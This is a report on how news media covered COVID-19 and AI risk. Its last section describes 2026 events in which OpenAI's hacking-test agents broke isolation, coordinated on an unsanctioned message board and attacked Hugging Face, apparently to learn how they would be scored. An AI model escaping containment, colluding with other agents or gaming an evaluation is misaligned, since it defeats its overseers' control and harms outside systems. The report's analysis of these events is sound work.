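Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2022) used this method in *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* to study whether people stayed at home. Their first version, from May 2020, estimated that a 10 percent increase in Fox viewership reduced the share of people staying at home by 1.3 percentage points. Their article of the same title for the University of Chicago's ProMarket (2020) reports that those viewers heard Laura Ingraham, another host, attack "so-called experts" and several of her colleagues urge Trump to abandon social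 distancing.

Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Fox News on Health Behavior during COVID-19*, applied the method to a wider range of behaviour. They combined ratings and channel positions with phone locations in 3,033 counties and shopping records from 581 zip codes. Moving Fox one standard deviation (38 places) closer to the start of the line-up led the average household to watch about 11 more minutes of it a week. Residents then spent 3.5 more minutes a day away from home and travelled 0.3 kilometres farther. Weekly spending on masks, hand sanitiser, toilet paper and similar goods, aggregated by zip code, was $106 lower.

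An extra 11 minutes of television a week seems too little to lead to almost 25 extra minutes outside. One explanation is that a few households watched much more while most did not change their viewing. Another is that channel numbers rarely change, so people in places where Fox has a low number have watched more of it for years. The method therefore can't separate the effect of Fox's March 2020 broadcasts from the effect of long exposure to its politics and distrust of scientists.

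Ash and colleagues tried to separate the two with a survey of 1,480 Americans. Hannity's viewers adopted about half a standard deviation fewer social distancing measures than people who did not watch him. Carlson's viewers showed no such difference. If years of watching Fox had been the only cause, the two audiences should have behaved alike. The evidence is correlational, but it agrees with the results of Bursztyn and colleagues.

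The studies agree less about deaths. Ash and colleagues' estimates of Fox's effect on infections and deaths were consistently above zero but not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the deaths that Bursztyn and colleagues attribute to Hannity's programme, because Fox also broadcast Carlson, and the channel's average effect could have been smaller than either host's. However, the survey data in Hegland and Zhang's *A Partisan Pandemic* did not support conservative media use as an explanation for polarised attitudes to the pandemic.

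Jean-Pierre Dubé, one of Simonov's co-authors, says in Chicago Booth Review's *The Capitalisn't of the US COVID Response* that viewers should turn to epidemiologists, not news anchors, for advice in a health crisis. That was good advice by late March, when epidemiologists broadly agreed on social distancing, but it was less clearly good in February, when some prominent experts were still saying that the risk was low. Carlson's older viewers were already taking precautions then, and they were better protected as a result.

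### Politicians and scientists in the news

Once governments started closing schools and businesses, politicians appeared in newspaper stories more often than scientists. Hart and colleagues searched 6,985 newspaper and network television stories from March 1 to May 26, 2020, for words that indicated politicians, such as "Trump" and "Cuomo", or scientists, such as "doctor" and "Fauci". In newspapers, mentions of politicians rose sharply between March 6 and 13 and stayed high, while mentions of scientists held fairly steady. On network television, scientists appeared about as often as politicians or more often, depending on the list of words used.

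Hart and colleagues found an average of 1.59 mentions of words from a general list of political words per newspaper article on COVID-19, compared with 1.33 in recent coverage of global warming. COVID-19 coverage became that political in about a week, while climate coverage took many years.

They also used software to compare the language around mentions of each party and found marked differences, which they call polarization. But the differences came mostly from which offices each party held, since a reporter covering an order to close restaurants could hardly avoid mentioning the governor who issued it. Republicans ran the federal government and several of the most prominent governors were Democrats, so stories about Republicans mentioned Washington and vaccines, while stories about Democrats mentioned New York and its hospitals.

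Myers (2025), in *Politicizing the Pandemic?*, examined how articles framed the pandemic and reached a different conclusion. He studied front-page articles published from February 21 to May 15, 2020, in the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and randomly chosen local papers, and found that partisan framing was infrequent, especially in the local papers. Both studies can be right, since an article can mention the president repeatedly without describing the pandemic as a fight between parties. Frequent mentions would still have given readers party cues. Hart and colleagues suggest that such coverage probably helped polarise opinion, but they did not measure its effect.

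### Bad news when cases fell

American coverage was also unusually negative. *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?* (Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook, 2020) used software to classify about 20,000 articles from January to July 2020, after training it on phrases from 200 articles that people had identified as strongly positive or negative. The software classed 91 percent of stories from major American outlets as negative, compared with 54 percent from major English-language outlets elsewhere. Adjusting for article length and week of publication reduced the gap to 25 percentage points. The tone of American coverage did not follow the number of new cases. From late April to late June, when cases were falling nationally, major outlets still mentioned increases more than five times as often as decreases.

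Those figures do not show that the stories were wrong. Cases were rising in some states while the national total fell, and American deaths passed 100,000 during the same weeks. The software may also have counted political stories as bad news, because the phrase "White House" was one of its strongest signs of a negative article.

Vaccine stories show how hard it is to say what the right tone would have been. On February 18 the *Oxford Mail*, a local British newspaper, reported that Sarah Gilbert's team at Oxford University was working on a vaccine and might develop it quickly. Sacerdote and colleagues found no coverage of her work in four leading American outlets until late April. CNN's story opened with England's chief medical officer saying the chance of a vaccine or treatment within the next calendar year was "incredibly small". Britain began vaccinating people that December. CNN had accurately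 quoted a well-qualified expert who turned out to be too pessimistic. A more useful story would also have explained that Gilbert's team expected to be faster because it had already worked on a vaccine for a related virus.

Readers may have encouraged the negative coverage. The most-read COVID-19 articles in the *New York Times* were 1.5 standard deviations more negative than the average article in the study. But this finding comes from one newspaper over about a month, and readers may click on an article because editors put it at the top of the page.

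Sacerdote and colleagues also found that Fox's COVID-19 stories were about as negative as CNN's. Hannity's statements in early March suggest that such measures of tone can mislead. A host who angrily accuses Democrats of spreading panic uses many negative words while telling viewers that the virus is nothing to fear. A count of negative words would miss the difference between warning about the virus and playing it down, which seems to have mattered most to viewers' behaviour.

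### Masks and the cost of a reversal

On February 29, 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. Five weeks later, the CDC advised everyone to cover their faces in public. WHO made a similar mistake in March 2020, when it stated as a fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. In 2021 it acknowledged that people could catch the virus through the air beyond close range.

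Adams had combined a claim about evidence with a request to save scarce supplies. Researchers had limited evidence on whether masks protected the public, but that was not evidence that masks fail. A reporter who wrote that masks don't work was presenting advice based partly on a shortage as a scientific finding. When the advice changed, the reporter's readers had reason to think that officials had been wrong or had misled them.

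The evidence on whether such reversals damage trust is mixed. Hart and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey from April 2020, conducted after the CDC changed its advice on masks, which found that confidence in medical scientists had risen since 2019 among Democrats and stayed flat among Republicans. The share of all Americans who told Pew they had a great deal of confidence in medical scientists later fell, from 40 percent in November 2020 to 29 percent in December 2021. By then people had also lived through school closures, vaccine mandates and a presidential election, any of which could have contributed.

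When Pew surveyed Americans in August 2021, 53 percent said changes in official advice had confused them, and about half said they had become less confident in the advice. But 61 percent said the changes made sense because scientific knowledge is always being updated, so some people must have found the changes both confusing and reasonable.

Survey experiments published in 2020 give better evidence of cause. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could raise support at first, but later reversals could weaken this gain or even reduce trust in science. The experiments concerned forecasts, not masks. Participants also read about a reversal within a short survey, whereas the new mask advice reached people over months, from many sources.

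Those sources covered masks differently. Delta Lab's *Controversy on the Small Screen* describes a 2022 working paper by Neumann and colleagues, who found that local television coverage of masks depended on whether Sinclair, a large conservative broadcaster, owned the station. Sacerdote and colleagues counted 8,756 stories in major American outlets about Trump and masks, and found that stories about Trump not wearing a mask outnumbered those about the benefits of masks. Someone who stopped trusting mask advice in the summer of 2020 may have been reacting to Trump as much as to the CDC's reversal.

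*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that officials, scientists and journalists treated uncertain policies as settled and dismissed reasonable critics. It shows that some pre-pandemic plans contained doubts about measures that governments later adopted, and reporters could have found those doubts at the time. This is good evidence that the press missed a real dispute, but comparing plans with policies doesn't measure how much trust the public lost as a result.

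## Artificial intelligence to mid-2026: who is quoted and which risks are covered

For years, few politicians appeared in coverage of artificial intelligence, whereas newspaper coverage of COVID-19 shifted towards politicians within about a week. Reporters covering AI wrote largely about products and often relied on the people who made them as sources. In 2023, after the success of the chatbot ChatGPT, hundreds of researchers and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction. The warning reached front pages and heads of government, but extinction appears in only a small share of stories in the largest counts of AI news, which run to October 2024.

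### Products and their makers

In 2018 Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 percent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to brain preservation. Twelve percent mentioned Elon Musk. Industry sources were nearly twice as common as academic ones and six times as common as government ones. The institute's press release puts industry's share at a third of articles, but Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* puts it at a third of individual sources. The second version is more plausible, since one article can quote several kinds of sources.

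Brennen pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. A general reporter with an hour can write up a product launch but can't easily test whether the product works. Other countries showed much the same pattern. According to Nielsen, Saba Rebecca Brause and her colleagues reviewed 30 studies of AI news and found that most described a steep rise in coverage, "largely positive evaluations" and an emphasis on economics. Most of that research predates ChatGPT, so it covers only the early period of AI news.

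*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) provides the last detailed picture of whose views of AI appeared in newspapers before ChatGPT. Its sample of 1,588 articles from eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers ends in November 2022, 13 days before OpenAI released the chatbot. Coders recorded each interpretation of AI and who voiced it. Journalists supplied 62.6 percent of the interpretations, business people 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. Of the interpretations that did not come from journalists, business people supplied about 36 percent and scientists 31 percent.

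Politicians made up a smaller share of voices than indexing would suggest. Few were arguing about AI at the time, and reporters turned to companies and laboratories instead. When the researchers also ran software over the same articles, politicians ranked first, with 32.8 percent of voices. But the software counted any politician who was the subject of a sentence, whether or not they had expressed a view on AI. Word counts like the one Hart and colleagues used for COVID-19 news have a similar weakness.

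### Cautious newspapers before ChatGPT

News coverage of AI was less consistently positive than the early studies suggest. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent. Few articles contained grand promises about AI, and more described it as falling short of earlier promises.

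The tone of articles varied with the sources they quoted. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether each article quoted people with a stake in the AI product it discussed, including university researchers who had built it.

| Sources quoted in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
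| Nobody invested, or no sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The subject of a story affects both its tone and its sources, which makes it hard to tell whether calling an outside expert leads a reporter to write a more critical story. A reporter covering a new translation app will call the company that made it, while one covering a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition will call the suspect's lawyer. The first story would probably be warmer even if both reporters had called the same people. Reporters could also raise doubts themselves. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38 percent of those in the *New York Times* emphasised costs, compared with 7 percent in the *Wall Street Journal*.

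These newspapers were cautious mainly about the companies' claims. Fifty-three percent of the articles described shortcomings of AI, such as clumsy or erratic behavior. Only five of the 208 mentioned fears of mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. Words such as "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and then usually in criticism of hype.

This scepticism was reasonable, given that IBM's Watson system had not transformed medicine as the company had promised. But ChatGPT appeared five months after the sample ended, and AI systems then improved much faster than most of these articles would have led readers to expect. Early comparisons of COVID-19 with flu had also led readers to underestimate what followed.

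### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on March 14, 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. Musk signed, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

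The letter warned of extinction, but also of propaganda, job losses and loss of control over civilisation. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a widely cited critique of language models, published a reply. They argued that the letter focused on an imagined future and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data.

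On March 29 *Time* published an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for two decades, argued that six months was far too short. The next day a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the briefing room laughed. The mood changed over the next two months. On May 1 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers.

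The extinction statement followed on May 30. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had kept it to one 22-word sentence, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems.

Morris (2026), in *VET*, a framework for analysing public talk about AI, argues that some signatories of the statement probably meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, and that headlines made extinction seem near. Her example is the *New York Times* headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". That headline summarised the statement fairly and gave no date. The problem was the statement, which omitted both a date and a probability so that people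 with very different views could sign it. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent over a century could endorse the same sentence as someone who put it at 50 percent over a decade. Reporters could have asked signatories how likely they thought extinction was, and over what period.

### What governments did next

No government imposed the moratorium, and the companies kept training larger models, but governments took other steps. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. On October 30 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and assigned federal agencies work on discrimination, privacy and jobs. Two days later Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic,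 harm".

All of this came after the letter and the statement, but much of it had earlier causes. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and by December 2022 member governments had agreed that it should cover general-purpose systems. The White House published principles for protecting people from harmful AI in October 2022. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies on May 4, 2023, almost four weeks before the extinction statement. ChatGPT may also have prompted both the warnings and the policies, because officials could see what it did.

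The statement clearly influenced one politician, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who repeated it almost word for word to the European Parliament in September. *Big bang, low bar* describes how officials in the White House and Downing Street were by then discussing whether AI threatened humanity's existence, a question that had recently seemed eccentric. Repeating a warning in a speech falls far short of changing a law, however, and the AI Act was already before the parliament.

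The best example of a change in policy comes from Britain. On March 29, as news of the pause letter spread, the government published a plan that relied on existing regulators and proposed no new law. In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on AI safety. News coverage may have helped change his priorities, but he had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. All three men signed the extinction statement six days later. The same people were warning ministers in private and the public through the news, so the order of events can't show which channel mattered more.

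Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, heard cloned voices, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. Aides' recollections are incomplete, but they are a useful check on accounts that attribute a policy to one letter. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

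### Which risks the news covered

The broadest count of AI news suggests that extinction did not dominate coverage in May 2023, although it made front pages that month. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find and summarise the negative effects of AI described in each article, then sort the summaries into categories. The model found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles. An article can count in several rows of the table.

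| Category of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive images, advice on making weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
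| Environmental | Use of energy and water | 1.9% |

The 7.2 percent that raised an existential risk comes to about 1,180 articles. That is less than 3 percent of the 42,853 articles about AI whose text the researchers obtained, a total that includes articles reporting no harm.

Existential risk ranks fifth of the six categories shown, but the researchers started with 12. They dropped the other six, including failures of AI systems and problems of governance, because GPT-4o was too poor at recognising them. Some of those could have been more common than existential risk. Even in the categories they kept, the model missed up to 30 percent of the examples that human coders had identified. An article about a chatbot that helps terrorists make a biological weapon would fall under content safety, although such a weapon could kill millions. The 7.2 percent therefore does not cover every kind of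 AI catastrophe.

The sample also leaves out most articles behind paywalls and counts each article once, whether it led the front page or ran as a brief item. An average over almost three years hides peaks such as the one in spring 2023. A reader who saw the extinction statement at the top of every news site for a day may remember it better than 50 scattered stories about privacy. The count is still good evidence that extinction did not dominate AI news.

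*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It uses the same news database and dates as the previous study, so the two overlap and don't confirm each other independently. It sorts harms into seven categories and places existential risk under failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that appeared in 20 percent of American articles reporting harms. That figure can't be used to measure coverage of extinction risk because the category also includes chatbots that make mistakes or have weak safeguards.

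The most common risk category in the United States was social, economic and environmental harm, at 37 percent. In Britain it was malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, at 38 percent. American outlets also differed by political leaning, sometimes within one category. In the category of AI system failures, left-wing outlets wrote about safeguards that users could easily break, while right-wing outlets wrote more about loss of control and extinction. In the discrimination category, left-wing outlets covered mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, and right-wing outlets covered chatbots they considered biased against conservatives.

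In the 27-country sample, too, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones, in 9.1 percent of articles reporting harms compared with 6.8 percent. This gap is much smaller than the one that opened over climate change. Still, the examples of discrimination show how readers on both sides could agree that AI is dangerous but disagree completely about what the government should do.

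João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied how the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* described AI from June 2020 to September 2023, rather than how often they mentioned each risk. According to the University of Manchester's release *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. The release doesn't give a count, so these comparisons may have appeared in only a small share of the newspapers' articles.

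Comparing AI to nuclear weapons or climate change frames its risks in different ways and suggests different remedies. Readers may associate nuclear weapons with treaties, inspections and control by a handful of governments, and climate change with gradual damage from profitable industries. Neither comparison fits AI well. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but anyone can copy a model's files once they are public, and climate scientists had measured warming long before governments agreed to limit it.

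Magalhães and Smit concluded that the newspapers went beyond hyping AI and presented it as inevitable, with only its direction still open. Magalhães said this framing served big technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who wanted to resist the technology altogether. His criticism applies to frightening stories as much as to enthusiastic ones, since a story about an unstoppable danger also leaves out the option of not building it. Coverage of the pause letter is a partial exception, because it reported a proposal to stop for at least six months.

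### Does extinction news distract people?

Even before ChatGPT was released, researchers worried that talk of extinction might crowd out other problems. In 2022 some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract from pressing issues. One said that vivid thought experiments are easy to talk about but do not necessarily describe the greatest risks. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In 2024 a committee of the British House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

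*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants, that tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and some read about AI's benefits.

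The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms such as biased decisions and job losses. Whatever they had read, participants worried more about these present harms than about extinction. If each experiment had 3,600 people divided equally into four groups, it would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between any two groups. The experiments could have missed a smaller drop in concern about present harms, but a large drop is unlikely, at least right after people read a few headlines.

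Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, wanted to know which messages would get the public involved in AI policy. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. In tests with 1,063 people, messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. If campaigners act on these findings, their worry about extinction could lead them to talk more about present harms.

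But attention is limited in a way that concern is not. A survey participant can be very worried about both bias and extinction, while a newspaper has only one lead story a day and a parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

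Content analysis can't settle whether stories about extinction have displaced stories about other harms either, because the total amount of AI news has grown. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories about the harms of AI in one year, none of them about extinction, and 300 the next, including 30 about extinction. Stories about other harms have fallen from 100 to 90 percent of the coverage but risen in number from 100 to 270. To show displacement, a researcher would need to know what the newspaper would have printed without the warnings about extinction. It might have printed 30 more stories about discrimination, or the warnings might have persuaded the editor to hire an AI reporter, who then wrote many of the 270.

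Government responses offer evidence on both sides of the debate over whether concern about catastrophe displaces attention to present harms. Biden's order covered discrimination and employment as well as the most powerful models. The Bletchley summit concentrated on the most advanced systems, and more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and researchers complained in an open letter that it had sidelined workers and communities already affected by AI. In a speech in London on the day the summit opened, Harris suggested that when a faulty algorithm removes an older person from a health plan, the harm is existential for that person. She seems to have thought the summit's agenda was too narrow, and she used the attention it drew to talk about present harms.

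### Who gains from the warnings

Critics have also asked why companies would say that their own products might kill everyone. One answer is that the warning advertises the technology by making it sound powerful. Another is that it encourages rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate that the government license the most capable models. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which focuses on poorer countries, repeats an argument that wealthy people's fear of extinction draws more investment into the digital economy while others suffer the consequences.

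*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies weaknesses in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current harms. Investment in AI did rise as talk of extinction spread, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, but this is poor evidence of a plan to draw attention to extinction, because the agreements would have silenced complaints about present and future harms alike. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation can distract from current harms, as can purely abstract discussion that plays those harms down.

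OpenAI's lobbying supports part of the critics' case. In a 2022 paper for European officials, which *Time* later published, the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. It was calling publicly for regulation of future systems while seeking lighter rules for one it already sold. But this weakens the claim that OpenAI wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors, because lighter rules would have helped those competitors too. Industries have more often denied that their products were dangerous, as makers of CFCs did in the 1970s. Not every AI company joined in the warnings. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, repeatedly dismissed them, and Meta also had a commercial interest in how the risks were judged.

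Many of the people who warn about AI have no product to sell, and some have acted against their own interest. Hinton gave up a senior post. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its agreement, even though he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. The company later let him keep them. Kasperson and colleagues' point about resignations in conscience applies here. Such departures are persuasive because the person gives something up. They are good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong about the odds of harm.

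Nielsen describes the technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt's criticism of what she calls the "AI panic". She and others also say reporters have paid too little attention to the small network of donors and groups behind the warnings. Many of these have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million in 2022, the year before the extinction statement. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute that published the pause letter. Musk registered a new AI company, X.AI, two weeks before that letter appeared.

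Some reporters did cover these connections. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* described how wealthy donors were paying for student groups devoted to AI risk. *Big bang, low bar* criticises that article for being dismissive of the risk itself. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellowships that placed AI staff in congressional offices. The complaint that stories usually don't mention who paid for the warnings may be right, but none of the content analyses above recorded how often they do, and nobody else seems to have measured it.

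Gebru's research institute, which concentrates on present harms, also depends on grants from foundations with their own priorities. A grant may be the reason someone holds a view, or the donor may have chosen someone who already held it. Hinton and Bengio were famous long before the donors became interested in them. Readers need to know about both the grant and the career to judge how much weight to give a warning.

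### Money in newsrooms

News organisations have also acquired financial interests in AI. The Associated Press announced in July 2023 that it would license part of its text archive to OpenAI. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, announced an agreement with OpenAI in May 2024. The *Journal* reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The *Washington Post* made an agreement with OpenAI in April 2025. The *Post*'s owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, then licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025.

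All three newspapers in Vicsek and colleagues' sample have since become business partners or legal opponents of AI companies. The partnerships can't explain why the *Journal* was the most positive of the three, because the sample ends more than a year before the first of them. A lawsuit also creates an interest, since a newspaper seeking damages benefits if readers think the defendant is careless. The *Times* discloses its lawsuit in articles on the two companies.

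Donors also pay for reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, which has also funded the organisation behind the extinction statement. Tarbell's policy is that donors have no say in what its fellows write. The Pulitzer Center also uses foundation money to run a network of journalists who investigate how governments and companies use AI in areas such as policing and welfare. In 2023 OpenAI promised $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news.

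A donor can influence coverage without asking for changes to an article. Paying for a reporter who specialises in catastrophic risk, or in welfare algorithms, will lead to more stories on that subject, even if every story is accurate and independent. Licensing income could instead make editors reluctant to offend a partner. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the public announcements show only that the money exists.

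Researchers could test whether the licensing deals affected coverage, because news organisations signed them at different times. They could compare how coverage of OpenAI changed at an outlet after its deal with how it changed over the same months at outlets without one. A difference would be better evidence of an effect than the existence of a contract, but it would not be conclusive, because an owner who is becoming friendlier to AI might sign a deal and hire friendlier editors in the same year.

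## Artificial intelligence in September 2026: the extinction warnings

Researchers have counted the themes in AI news only up to October 2024, and extinction was a minor one. In September 2026, it led national television news in the United States. A researcher at Anthropic had resigned, and a senior colleague had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Within a week, the heads of rival companies had called for slower development and President Trump had called the danger a hoax. Much of the political response had begun earlier, after an incident that summer, though commentators described it as sudden and credited the warnings.

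### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could hack computers. Some of the agents got out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August, after an investigation, that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

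OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed such breaches within about a week of each other, after models escaped from tests and entered real computer systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

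Unlike the warnings of 2023, the break-in gave reporters an actual event to cover. They could question the company that lost control of the agents, the company the agents attacked and an outside investigator. The agents' messages were also vivid, and one of those quoted by Sanders's office read "We should obey collective". The break-in had what Kasperson and colleagues call high signal value. It showed that agents could work together against their restrictions and that a leading company could fail to notice. It did not show that such agents could kill everyone, which would require much greater abilities and the failure of every later attempt to stop them.

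Politicians and AI workers began responding before September. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 30, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. On August 10, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Amodei with questions about the incidents Anthropic had disclosed. In a follow-up on September 2, he called the company's answers insufficient and complained that it had not released its logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

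The next day Casar and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency set safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

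"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines it more broadly to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under a strict reading, the first part of this definition might cover systems already on sale. A reporter who wrote only that Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence would have left out the part of the bill most likely to affect existing companies.

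### From a resignation to a hoax

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, five days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

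Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted his post, which put the chance of that outcome at ">10% within the next decade" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, for superintelligence. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) included his qualification that the risk from existing models was "low". A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

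Coxon and Hubinger had made different claims. Coxon described what other people in the industry believed, and gave no probability but a limit of a little over four years. Hubinger gave his own probability, over a ten-year period. GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how AI would wipe people out.

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. One of his reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, so each generation arrives faster. He thought this had begun across the industry. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet" with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

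Amodei's plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that none of this meant halting model training.

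The heads of two rivals responded favourably. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, also backed the proposal. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies buy, disagreed and called the risks overblown.

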